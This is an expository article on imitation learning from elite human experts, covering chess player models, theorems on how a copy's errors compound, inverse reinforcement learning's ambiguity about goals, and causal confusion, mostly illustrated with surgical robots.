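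AI developers use panels in a similar way for work that has no single right answer. For HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. A smaller version uses 34 criteria that OpenAI validated by checking that several physicians agreed. Requiring agreement makes the standard easier to defend but discards points on which good physicians differ.

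GDPval (2025), another OpenAI test, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. These graders agreed with one another about 71% of the time, so a model trained to satisfy one of them would learn some preferences that other graders don't share.

### Models that take a skill level or a person as input

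Engineers can train a model to imitate many people and choose later which person or skill level it should imitate. Chess is the best-studied case, because Lichess has recorded huge numbers of games by players of known strength.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict the move a human chess player would make. The researchers trained each network on 12 million games between players in a single rating band, with the nine bands ranging from about 1100 to 1900. They tested the networks on about 500,000 positions per band, excluding opening moves and moves made with little time left.

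The Maia networks' best reported accuracy in matching human moves ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%, and each network did best on players near the level it had trained on. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time. Reducing how far ahead it looked did not make it resemble weaker players, since even the restricted versions matched strong players more often than weak ones. A program can win as often as a 1,500-rated human and still play quite differently, so a system that matches experts' results may not match their decisions.

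Later versions replace the separate networks with one model for all skill levels. *Maia-2* (2024) takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces its successor, Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves, a figure that Hanna cites. Most Lichess players are of middling strength, so the developers resampled the games to give every skill level equal weight in training. Resampling keeps the majority from outweighing the strongest players, but it can't add strong players who were never in the data. The original Maia networks became less accurate on players rated above 1900, the top of their training range.

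In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) adjusted Maia to individual players rather than to a group at one skill level. They started from the 1900 network and continued training it on one person's games, which raised accuracy on that person's moves by more than four percentage points on average. Given 100 games by an unknown player from a pool of 400, they could identify the player 98% of the time by checking whose model best predicted the moves. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone. A more faithful copy of a player therefore predicts their blunders better, as well as their good moves.

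The players in that experiment were not elite. Their ratings averaged between 1000 and 2000, and the researchers selected people with many thousands of games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that the personalized models beat the general one only when a player had about 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games would take 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

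Maia4All needs only 20 games from a new player. It first trains on "prototype" players with long records, then finds the prototype most similar to the new player and adjusts from there. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Needing so few games is useful with elite experts, whose time is scarce, but most of the model's information about the new person comes from other people. If nobody in the pool played like a world champion, the method would have little relevant data for modeling one.

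Hanna's experiment modeled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained a general model on games that excluded all eight, modeled each player's style from games against opponents outside the group, and then had the eight models play one another. Hanna kept the 1,609 real games among the eight out of training and used them as the test.

One method of personalization mainly brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones, while another mainly improved the match in openings. For openings, the correct pairing of models with players fitted better than any of the other 40,319 possible pairings, so the models had learned something specific to each person. But which aspect of a player's behavior they captured depended on the method, and a single accuracy score would not have shown this. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*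 (2026) makes the related criticism that move accuracy treats each decision as having one correct answer, although people vary from game to game.

The copies in *Amadeus* took their style from the recordings, but some of their strength came from a chess engine. Hanna's general model had learned from players of all skill levels, so Hanna used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely in the simulated games.

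## Mathematical results on how a copy's errors grow

Researchers scored most of the chess models on positions that human players had reached. When a robot sews or flies, its errors compound, so it can perform much worse than its score on an expert's recordings suggests. Several theorems address the size of this gap.

### The quadratic bound

The best-known result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Take a task of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 (all is well) and 1 (complete failure). Behavioural cloning has produced a policy, the copy, that picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert reaches. The bound follows in three steps:

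1. Until the copy first departs from the expert's actions, it meets only situations that the expert would also have met, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ still applies.
2. The chance that it departs at least once is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$.
3. After departing, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it fails at every step from then on, which costs at most $T$.

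Multiplying the chance of departure by the largest possible cost gives

$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; T\varepsilon \times T \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\hat{\pi})$ and $J(\pi^*)$ are the expected total costs of the copy and the expert.

Suppose the task has 100 steps and the copy matches the expert 99.9% of the time, so that $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Up to one run in ten then contains a departure, and each departure can add up to 100 to the cost, so the excess cost can reach 10. If a mistake added to the cost only on the step where it happened, the excess would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task would raise the 10 to 40 and the 0.1 to 0.2.

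Some tasks reach the bound. If a copy makes all its mistakes on the first step, in 10% of runs, and never recovers from them, its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but its excess cost is exactly 10. If the same mistakes were spread evenly over the task, the excess cost would be about 4.9.

The derivation assumes that an action either matches the expert's or doesn't, and that the penalty for any step is at most 1. It also uses the copy's true error rate in the situations the expert encounters, which is usually higher than its error rate on the training recordings. It assumes nothing about whether mistakes can be repaired, so its result is pessimistic for many tasks.

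*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound for tasks where recovery is possible. The excess cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If a surgeon could correct any mistake at a cost of 5, the excess in the example would be at most 0.5. For an irreversible mistake, such as cutting an artery, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

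In this version, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the *copy* reaches. A copy can benefit from a recoverable task only if it has learned how to act after a mistake.

### Recoveries missing from the recordings

Researchers who copied pilots in a flight simulator remarked in 1992 that good pilots give poor training data. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a surgeon lets the needle twist in the instrument's jaws once in 500 attempts. The chance that 100 recordings contain at least one such slip is

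$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 0.18$$

So there is an 82% chance that none of the recordings shows how she deals with it. It would take about 1,500 recordings to have a 95% chance of capturing even one example, and one is rarely enough to learn from.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but slips may depend on the person. Suppose one surgeon in ten twists the needle once in 50 attempts and the other nine never do. The average rate is still one in 500, but if the engineers record 100 attempts by a single surgeon picked at random, the chance of seeing a slip falls to about 9%. Recording more surgeons would help, though a project that selects them for clean technique would tend to exclude the one who slips, whose recoveries it needs to record.

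Ross and colleagues saw the effect of training without examples of recovery in two video games. In a kart-racing game, they trained a program to steer by using a human player's laps as examples. Adding more laps didn't make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position.

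### Asking the expert again

The copy's own runs are a much better source of such situations. If it twists the needle once in 20 attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a twist. Ross and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a copy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those situations.
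4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineers keep the version that performs best in validation. In the kart game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 situations, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, so the kart needed far fewer rounds than you would expect from the theory for a lap of that length.

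At five steering decisions a second, 20 rounds in the kart game take a little over an hour of the expert's time. That is not much to ask for a game, but a leading surgeon would have to come back after every round of training and label mistakes she would never make. She would also have to give her answers without controlling the instruments. People steer partly by reacting to the effect of their last movement, so her answers may differ from what she would do when operating. If she answered later from video, the procedure would be more like the interviews in which surgeons left out much of what they do.

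The method is also dangerous outside a simulator, because it lets an unfinished copy make mistakes. A test pilot would have to sit in an aircraft while the copy flew it towards a stall. In surgery, the early rounds would have to use mock tissue, which may not behave like a patient's. The 454 demonstrations that Haworth and colleagues recorded from failed positions were a less demanding, one-round version of the same idea. Even one round is impossible if the expert has retired or died.

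### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

For years, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning is bound to do badly on long tasks unless the expert keeps helping. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this isn't always so. They studied copies trained with the *log loss*, which penalizes a copy according to how little probability it gave to the action the expert took. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy's shortfall in total score is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

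$$8R \,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the range of possible total scores, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among. The length of the task, $T$, doesn't appear.

The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. Two runs that start alike stay identical until the copy and the expert first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. In the earlier example, that chance was at most 0.1. The copy therefore loses at most 0.1 if the task has a single score of 0 or 1 at the end, but it can lose 10 if each of the 100 steps counts for a point, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. Their result still holds, but it takes the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues showed that $n$ demonstrations can keep the chance of *any* disagreement low, however long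 the run is.

This result depends on several conditions that may not hold for human experts. One of the candidate policies must behave exactly like the expert, which is doubtful if a surgeon acts on forces that the recording doesn't contain. The policy must also use the same adjustable numbers at every step, as most neural networks do. If it learned separate numbers for each step, the dependence on $T$ would return.

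When an expert acts partly at random, the guaranteed error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent expert. If the policy isn't given the surgeon's identity, a pool of surgeons who handle the same situation differently is much like a single inconsistent expert, which is another drawback of averaging over people who disagree.

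The formula also guarantees little when $n$ is small. With only a million candidate policies, it takes about 1,400 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the score range. With 100 demonstrations, the guaranteed limit is larger than the whole range and therefore useless.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues found that a copy's shortfall didn't grow significantly with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex policy. The experts and the copies were neural networks of the same design, so a perfect copy was possible.

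Under the same conditions, DAgger has no general advantage on long tasks, though it can still help greatly with particular ones. For example, an expert's first move may be very hard to copy, while a wrong first move is easy to correct on the next step. A copy trained on the expert's corrections doesn't need to master the first move.

### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's errors can grow exponentially when actions can vary by any amount, as with surgical instruments and aircraft controls. This can happen even in *stable* tasks, where the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. In the stable tasks they constructed, if the copy's actions depend smoothly on the current situation, its error in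 use over $T$ steps can be at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's recordings, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. In systems that aren't stable on their own, the factor can be $2^T$, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid it.

A simplified, unstable version of their argument shows how this happens. Let $x_t$ be the instrument's distance from its proper path at step $t$, and $u_t$ the correction:

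$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

The sign is fixed, and the expert knows it. She can cancel any error at once, and $x$ is zero in all her recordings, so the copy cannot learn the sign from them. Suppose the copy corrects in proportion to the error, with $u_t = kx_t$. Each step then multiplies the error by $1.1 + k$ if the sign is positive and by $-1.1 + k$ if it is negative. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.1 or more. At a factor of 1.1, an error of 0.01 mm grows to more than 1 mm after 50 steps.

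In the stable case, doing nothing would be safe, but the copy has to match the expert's actions in the demonstrated situations, and those actions cancel an interaction that had been keeping errors in check. One version of the system then needs a firm push back against an error, while the same push destabilizes the other version, and the recordings from the two versions look identical.

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, the copy's errors in use rose during training while its errors on held-out expert data fell. An engineer who watched only the held-out errors would have thought training was going well, even though random actions worked better than any of the learned policies.

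These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, which rely on the copy matching the expert's action exactly. That is realistic in chess, with only a few moves to choose from. With continuous movement, a copy that is always a thousandth of a millimetre off never matches, so $\varepsilon = 1$. Over 100 steps, Ross and Bagnell's bound is then 10,000, which is true but uninformative because the total cost can't exceed 100. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is uninformative in the same way when the situation fully determines the expert's continuous actions. Their walking figure had continuous actions and still did well, which is consistent with the result from Simchowitz and colleagues, who proved only that some tasks are this hard.

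Engineers can restore exact matching by rounding each movement to one of a limited set. But Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can also compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding error adds to the error from having too few demonstrations, and that in the worst case the total grows at least in proportion to $T$, even in systems with a form of stability.

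### Predicting several actions at once

One common remedy is *action chunking*, in which the copy predicts its next several actions and carries them all out before looking at the situation again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in a stable system. A copy that reacts at every step can respond to a small error with a bad correction, then respond to the result with a worse one. During a chunk the copy doesn't react, and the system's stability makes the error fade. If errors shrink by 10% per step, only about 12% of an error is left after 20 steps. With long enough chunks, the total error in use stays within a constant multiple of the copying error, regardless of $T$.

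The proof requires the copy to carry out the chunk, so predicting several actions but using only the first doesn't help. The system must also be stable without feedback. Robots often meet this condition when the policy sets where the gripper should go and a fast low-level controller drives the motors. Zhang and colleagues found chunking disastrous on a simulated running robot without such a controller. Even in a suitable system, a copy halfway through a chunk can't respond if the needle slips.

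Chunking also has a more basic limit. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that a chunk of ten actions may be ten times as likely to contain a mistake as a single action. In that case, making a tenth as many decisions doesn't improve the quadratic bound.

Later experiments suggest that chunking often helps for other reasons. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from camera images taken several steps earlier did as well as chunking or better. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the image ten steps before, so part of the benefit may come from matching the way people act. In some other settings, the delay didn't explain the whole gain. Lazzati and colleagues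 attribute the rest to a chunking policy learning to predict actions across a variety of time gaps, which makes it behave like several models combined.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that compounding errors alone couldn't explain why robots do better when they take new observations less often. The exception was the smallest data set, with 100 demonstrations, where compounding errors played a significant role. Projects that rely on elite experts are likely to have similarly little data.

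### Disturbing the expert during the demonstration

Engineers can also record the missing recoveries by pushing the expert off course. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which the machine adds a small random movement to each of the expert's actions. The recording keeps the action she intended, and her next actions show how she corrects the disturbance. For smooth systems that the expert can keep stable, they proved that the copy's error in use grows at most in proportion to $T$, even if the system is unstable without her.

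The recording should leave out the random movements. Otherwise the copy learns to imitate the noise, which was catastrophic in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Some demonstrations should also be undisturbed, because the random movements shift the expert away from her normal path, and the copy needs to learn that path too. With both precautions, one round of data collection improved the simulated running robot about as much as DAgger did.

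This suits a scarce expert much better than DAgger does, because she doesn't have to come back. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth when the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations, and the disturbances provide some of that spread. But the experts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were trained neural networks, which act the same way however much the machine disturbs them. A surgeon might respond by slowing down or gripping harder. Nobody could shake her instruments during a real operation, and Zhang and colleagues say that random disturbances may be undesirable in very dexterous tasks. Small disturbances are also unlikely to produce a rare event such as a dropped needle, so she would have to stage one.

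Another approach trains the copy on both the expert's actions and how those actions change. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds the copy's drift by its copying error times a factor that can grow exponentially with time. The extra training reduces the copying error but doesn't change the factor, which comes from the environment.

### What the bounds can predict about a real robot

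Worst-case results show that no score on an expert's recordings is enough by itself to certify a robot for a long task with continuous movements. They also explain why 1,000 more examples of flawless stitches may help less than 50 examples of recovering from mistakes.

The theorems are much less useful for predicting how a particular robot will behave, because that depends on quantities they take as given. Goyal (2026) tried to measure one of these quantities in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. Goyal added a small error to a robot's action at many points in twelve simulated tasks and tracked the error over the next steps. At most points, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. At the rest, errors grew more often than they faded, and giving the policy a new observation rarely made a growing error shrink.

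So the steady fading that the chunking proof assumes was uncommon, but errors usually grew far more slowly than in the worst case. At the median rate in human demonstrations, an error would grow by about 24% over 24 steps when moving a can and by about 50% when fitting a square nut onto a peg. An error that doubled at every step would grow 17-million-fold over the same 24 steps. The growth rate also varied during a task, whereas the theorems use a single rate.

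The bounds also cannot predict what happens when conditions change. The error rate $\varepsilon$ applies to the situations in which it was measured, and a surgical robot operating on unfamiliar tissue may have a much higher one from the first step. The remaining option is to run the robot and count its failures, which also takes more trials than most studies have. If a robot completes 30 stitches out of 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

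## Proofs and experiments on misreading an expert's goal

A robot that had the expert's goal as well as her movements could work out how to recover from a slip she never made. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer that goal from recordings, but a surprisingly wide range of goals can fit the recordings alone.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the situation. Let $V(s)$ be the total future reward a surgeon can expect from situation $s$ if she carries on as she does, with each further step into the future counting for less by a factor $\gamma$, the *discount*. Her behaviour is optimal if, in every situation, her action $a^*$ leads on average to situations worth at least as much as those that any other action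 $a$ would lead to:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof.

A constant reward always passes this test. If every step earns one point and $\gamma$ is 0.99, every situation is worth 100 points whatever the surgeon does, so the two sides are equal and dropping the needle would also be optimal.

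An engineer can rule out constant rewards by hand, but sensible goals that happen to favour the same behaviour are harder to rule out. On a straight wound, the needle's shortest path may also be the one that pulls least on the tissue, so the recordings fit both a surgeon who wants to save time and one who wants to protect the tissue. To settle on a single reward, early algorithms chose the one under which the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but that reward needn't be the surgeon's goal.

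Varying the environment can reduce this kind of ambiguity. On a curved wound, the shortest path might pull harder, so her choice would show whether she cares more about a short path or a gentle pull. If an expert always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments can remove the ambiguity, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward. But human experts make mistakes, which create a problem that more environments can't solve.

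### Separating goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a goal plus a *planner*, meaning whatever turns that goal into behaviour, including biases and lapses. They prove that any goal fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. A surgeon whose needle always lands on the mark may want to hit it and be good at sewing, or she may want to miss it and fail every time. The second explanation is absurd, but her behaviour is consistent with both.

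Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given goal and planner, and they show that this doesn't help:

1. Any correct account of the surgeon's goal and planner is enough to generate her behaviour. A description of the behaviour alone is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest such account.
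2. A few more lines of code turn that description into a useless account, in which her goal is to do exactly what she did and she achieves it perfectly. This account is therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few characters. "Wants to hit the mark and is skilled" is about as simple as "wants to miss it and always does the opposite of what she should".

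More recordings wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner can predict what the person would do in every situation. But the proof depends on a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that an accurate account of human goals and errors would be much longer than the useless ones. They point out that such an account would have to state the exact size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

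The solution is to assume something about how people fall short of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's errors. Some assumptions are easy to make, such as that a surgeon is trying to be accurate. It is much harder to know what to assume about an action that might be either part of her skill or a lapse.

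### Why did the surgeon pause?

Suppose a surgeon is about to cut tissue near an artery. She holds the scissors still for three seconds and then cuts. The recording shows the wound and the instruments, but not the rest of the room.

| Explanation | How it fits the recording | What it makes a robot do with no trainee present |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | She is checking where the artery runs before a cut she can't undo | Stop, check, and cut once the view is clear |
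| Fatigue | It is late in a long operation and her attention has lapsed | Cut without stopping |
| Teaching | A trainee is watching, and she is giving him time to see the anatomy | Cut without stopping, because nobody needs the time |

An engineer who is unsure whether the surgeon's three-second pause is a lapse or a precaution should have the robot keep it, because copying a lapse wastes three seconds, while removing a precaution drops a safety check. The pause protects the patient only if the robot uses it to look for the artery, and behavioural cloning might teach the robot only to hold the scissors still.

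A surgeon's teaching can mislead a robot in another way. If the surgeon pauses before each cut to teach a trainee who attends every recorded operation but never appears on camera, an algorithm could infer that the surgeon values pausing for its own sake. The robot would then pause before each cut even when there is no one to teach.

Engineers can test these explanations by recording the surgeon under different conditions. Pausing only near arteries suggests caution, and pausing only when the trainee is present suggests teaching. Longer pauses late in the day would suggest fatigue, though a surgeon who knows she is tired may also take more care. Each test relies on an assumption about how cautious, tired or teaching surgeons behave. The tests also cannot separate the explanations if trainees attend only difficult operations and those are always in the afternoon.

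Engineers could also ask her why she paused, but she may not know. It may be more useful to show her the cut with and without the pause and ask which she would want from a robot working alone. She can answer that without reconstructing what she was thinking. They could also let the robot practise on mock tissue while she stops or corrects it. If she keeps hurrying it through its pauses, she probably doesn't want them.

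### Experts who are only usually right

Most methods need a precise assumption about mistakes that they can apply to thousands of actions. The most common one is that the expert is *noisily rational*: she takes better actions more often, but not always. In symbols, she chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions $b$ that she could take. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfection.

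Suppose she pauses before 80 of 100 similar cuts. Pausing is then four times as likely as cutting at once, so $\beta$ times the difference in $Q$ between the two must equal $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Engineers would infer that pausing is worth 1.39 points more than cutting at once if they set $\beta$ to 1, but only 0.28 points more if they set it to 5.

Both values make pausing the better action, so a robot that maximizes either reward will pause every time. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that, with unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ alone doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. The error does matter if engineers later combine that reward with another one. A penalty of one point for each delay would outweigh a pause worth 0.28 points but not one worth 1.39.

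The robot also pauses before the 20 cuts where the surgeon didn't, because the model treats each missing pause as a mistake. If she had a clear view of the artery in those 20 cases and the recording doesn't show how clear her view was, the robot has reversed a sensible decision.

A wrong $\beta$ does more harm when there are few recordings. Suppose the true $\beta$ is 1 and pausing is better by one point, so the surgeon cuts at once about 27% of the time. An algorithm starts with equal odds on this goal and its opposite, in which cutting at once is better by one point. In five recordings, there is about a one-in-eight chance that she cuts at once more often than she pauses. If she does so three times out of five, the odds in favour of the wrong goal are $e^{\beta}$ to 1. That is 2.7 to 1 with the correct $\beta$ of 1, but 148 to 1 if the engineers have set it to 5, in which case a robot would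 give the wrong goal a probability of more than 99%.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks, where setting $\beta$ too high did far more harm than setting it too low. Setting it too high is a particular danger with elite experts because their reputation encourages researchers to choose a high value.

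Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring $\beta$ instead of guessing it. They gave each simulated person a known goal, observed how well the person pursued it, and chose the $\beta$ that fitted best. With a surgeon, engineers might ask her to hit a mark and ignore everything else, then measure how often she misses. In the simulations, fitting $\beta$ worked almost as well as knowing the true value. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were overoptimistic or pessimistic.

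Fitting $\beta$ also helped in a test with seven human users, who gave demonstrations using controls the researchers had deliberately made slippery. Fitting it made little difference when the users only compared pairs of attempts, because they nearly always picked the better one.

When a simulated person was erratic, the best comparison also carried more information about the goal than a demonstration did, even with the same $\beta$ for both. A demonstration is a choice among all possible performances, and much of what an erratic person does is irrelevant to what the engineer wants to learn. For a comparison, the engineer can pick two attempts that differ only in the relevant way. Demonstrations carried more information when the person was highly reliable, so an elite surgeon's recordings may still be the better source for what she does well, while comparisons would be more useful for steps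 where she is inconsistent.

### How small modelling mistakes distort the goal

No real expert follows the noisily rational formula exactly, but Skalse and Abate's 2022 proofs give some reassurance. If engineers only need the inferred goal to have the same *best* behaviour as the true one, the noisily rational model works for any expert who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often in each situation. A model that assumes the expert is always optimal allows no departure from optimal behaviour. The surgeon who pauses before 80% of cuts meets the noisily rational model's condition if she is being cautious. If she pauses because of fatigue, her most frequent action is a mistake, and the inferred goal will wrongly favour it.

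The guarantee also requires engineers to have the right discount and the right account of how actions change the situation. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct goal, although they had written in 2022 that it would "presumably" give one. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, and at that distance the two have almost nothing in common.

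A tiny error can do so much damage because some additions to a reward have no effect on behaviour. If each situation $s$ has an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, we can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so we can't tell from recordings whether they are there. But if the algorithm uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and the right value is 0.98, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over at every step. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 for one position of the needle, the robot earns an extra 10 points each time the needle arrives there.

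Nothing would lead an algorithm biased toward small, simple rewards to add such a large $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate's result is about the worst case, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is still among them.

They also proved that almost identical behaviour can come from opposite goals. Suppose one surgeon prefers to start a stitch on the left by 0.004 points, another prefers the right by the same amount, and $\beta$ is 1 for both. The first starts on the left 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%. Telling them apart would take about half a million recordings of each surgeon. Confusing them does little harm here, since neither cares much. The same near-even split could come from a surgeon who cares a great deal but acts almost at random, though that hardly describes an elite expert.

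The result on how actions change the situation matters more for surgery. If an algorithm models the tissue as slightly stiffer than it is, it isn't guaranteed to find the right goal. Even with a perfect model of both the surgeon and the tissue, a reward inferred on one kind of tissue may produce the wrong behaviour on another. This weakens one of the main arguments for inferring goals, that they carry over to new settings better than movements do. They may often do so in practice, but recordings from a single setting can't guarantee it.

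### When the expert knows something the recording lacks

All these methods compare an expert's action with the recorded situation. A surgeon who has studied a patient's scan knows which side of a duct the artery runs on and goes in from the other side. If the recording doesn't include the scan, a policy can learn that surgeons go in confidently from one side or the other without learning how to choose the side.

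*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can leave a policy confident as well as wrong. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who has learned the prize's location always opens the right box. A model trained on her choices correctly predicts that whichever box she opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, because she opens each box in half of the recordings. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in its training data had one, but the correct probability is one half.

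The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as evidence of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the choice as an *intervention*, an action from outside the chain of causes in the recordings. The model then learns from what happens after it opens a box, but not from the fact that it chose that box.

This error can persist even when the model keeps getting evidence against it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated a game in which one of five levers is correct for the whole round. An expert who knows the correct lever pulls it most of the time. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but it is sometimes false. The model imitating the expert sees only the pulls and the signals.

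Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Each time she pulls a lever, the odds that it is the correct one, relative to any other, go up by a factor of 36. A copy that treats its own pulls as hers also multiplies the odds by 36, even when it pulled at random. If the signal is right 95% of the time, a "wrong" signal divides the odds by 19. So after the copy pulls a wrong lever and gets a "wrong" signal, its odds that the lever is correct nearly double, and it pulls the same lever again. If the signal is right 98% of the time, the odds fall by about a quarter, and the copy can stop pulling that lever.

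Swamy and colleagues found such abrupt changes in their simulations. In some settings the copy matched the expert, while in others it repeated its first guess for 2,000 pulls and did no better than chance.

A better expert makes this worse. If she pulled the correct lever 99% of the time, each pull would multiply the odds by 396, and the signal would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh it. Copies of experts who made more mistakes succeeded in a wider range of settings. Because elite experts seldom choose wrongly, their copies are the most likely to stick to a first guess.

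The simplest remedy is to record what the expert sees, such as the scan, and give it to the policy. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes an algorithm for deciding when imitation can succeed without the missing information, such as car horns that a driver hears but a video data set doesn't contain. To use it, engineers first have to draw a correct diagram of what influences what.

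Another remedy is to let the copy act during training and have the expert correct it, as in DAgger. The copy then learns that its own earlier choices are not evidence about the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues proved that such interaction lets the copy match the expert's average performance over a long enough run, if its observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and it can recover from early mistakes. The second condition fails if, for example, the copy cuts an artery while finding out where the artery is.

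### Causal confusion

Extra information in the input can also make a policy fail. For example, if an assistant brings in a suction tube whenever the surgeon begins to cut, a policy trained on the video may learn to cut when the tube appears. Without an assistant, it would never begin to cut.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. On the expert's recordings this prediction is nearly perfect, but on the road the light never comes on, because the policy is waiting for it before braking. An early autopilot trained on human pilots made a related error and got a rule about thrust and airspeed the wrong way round.

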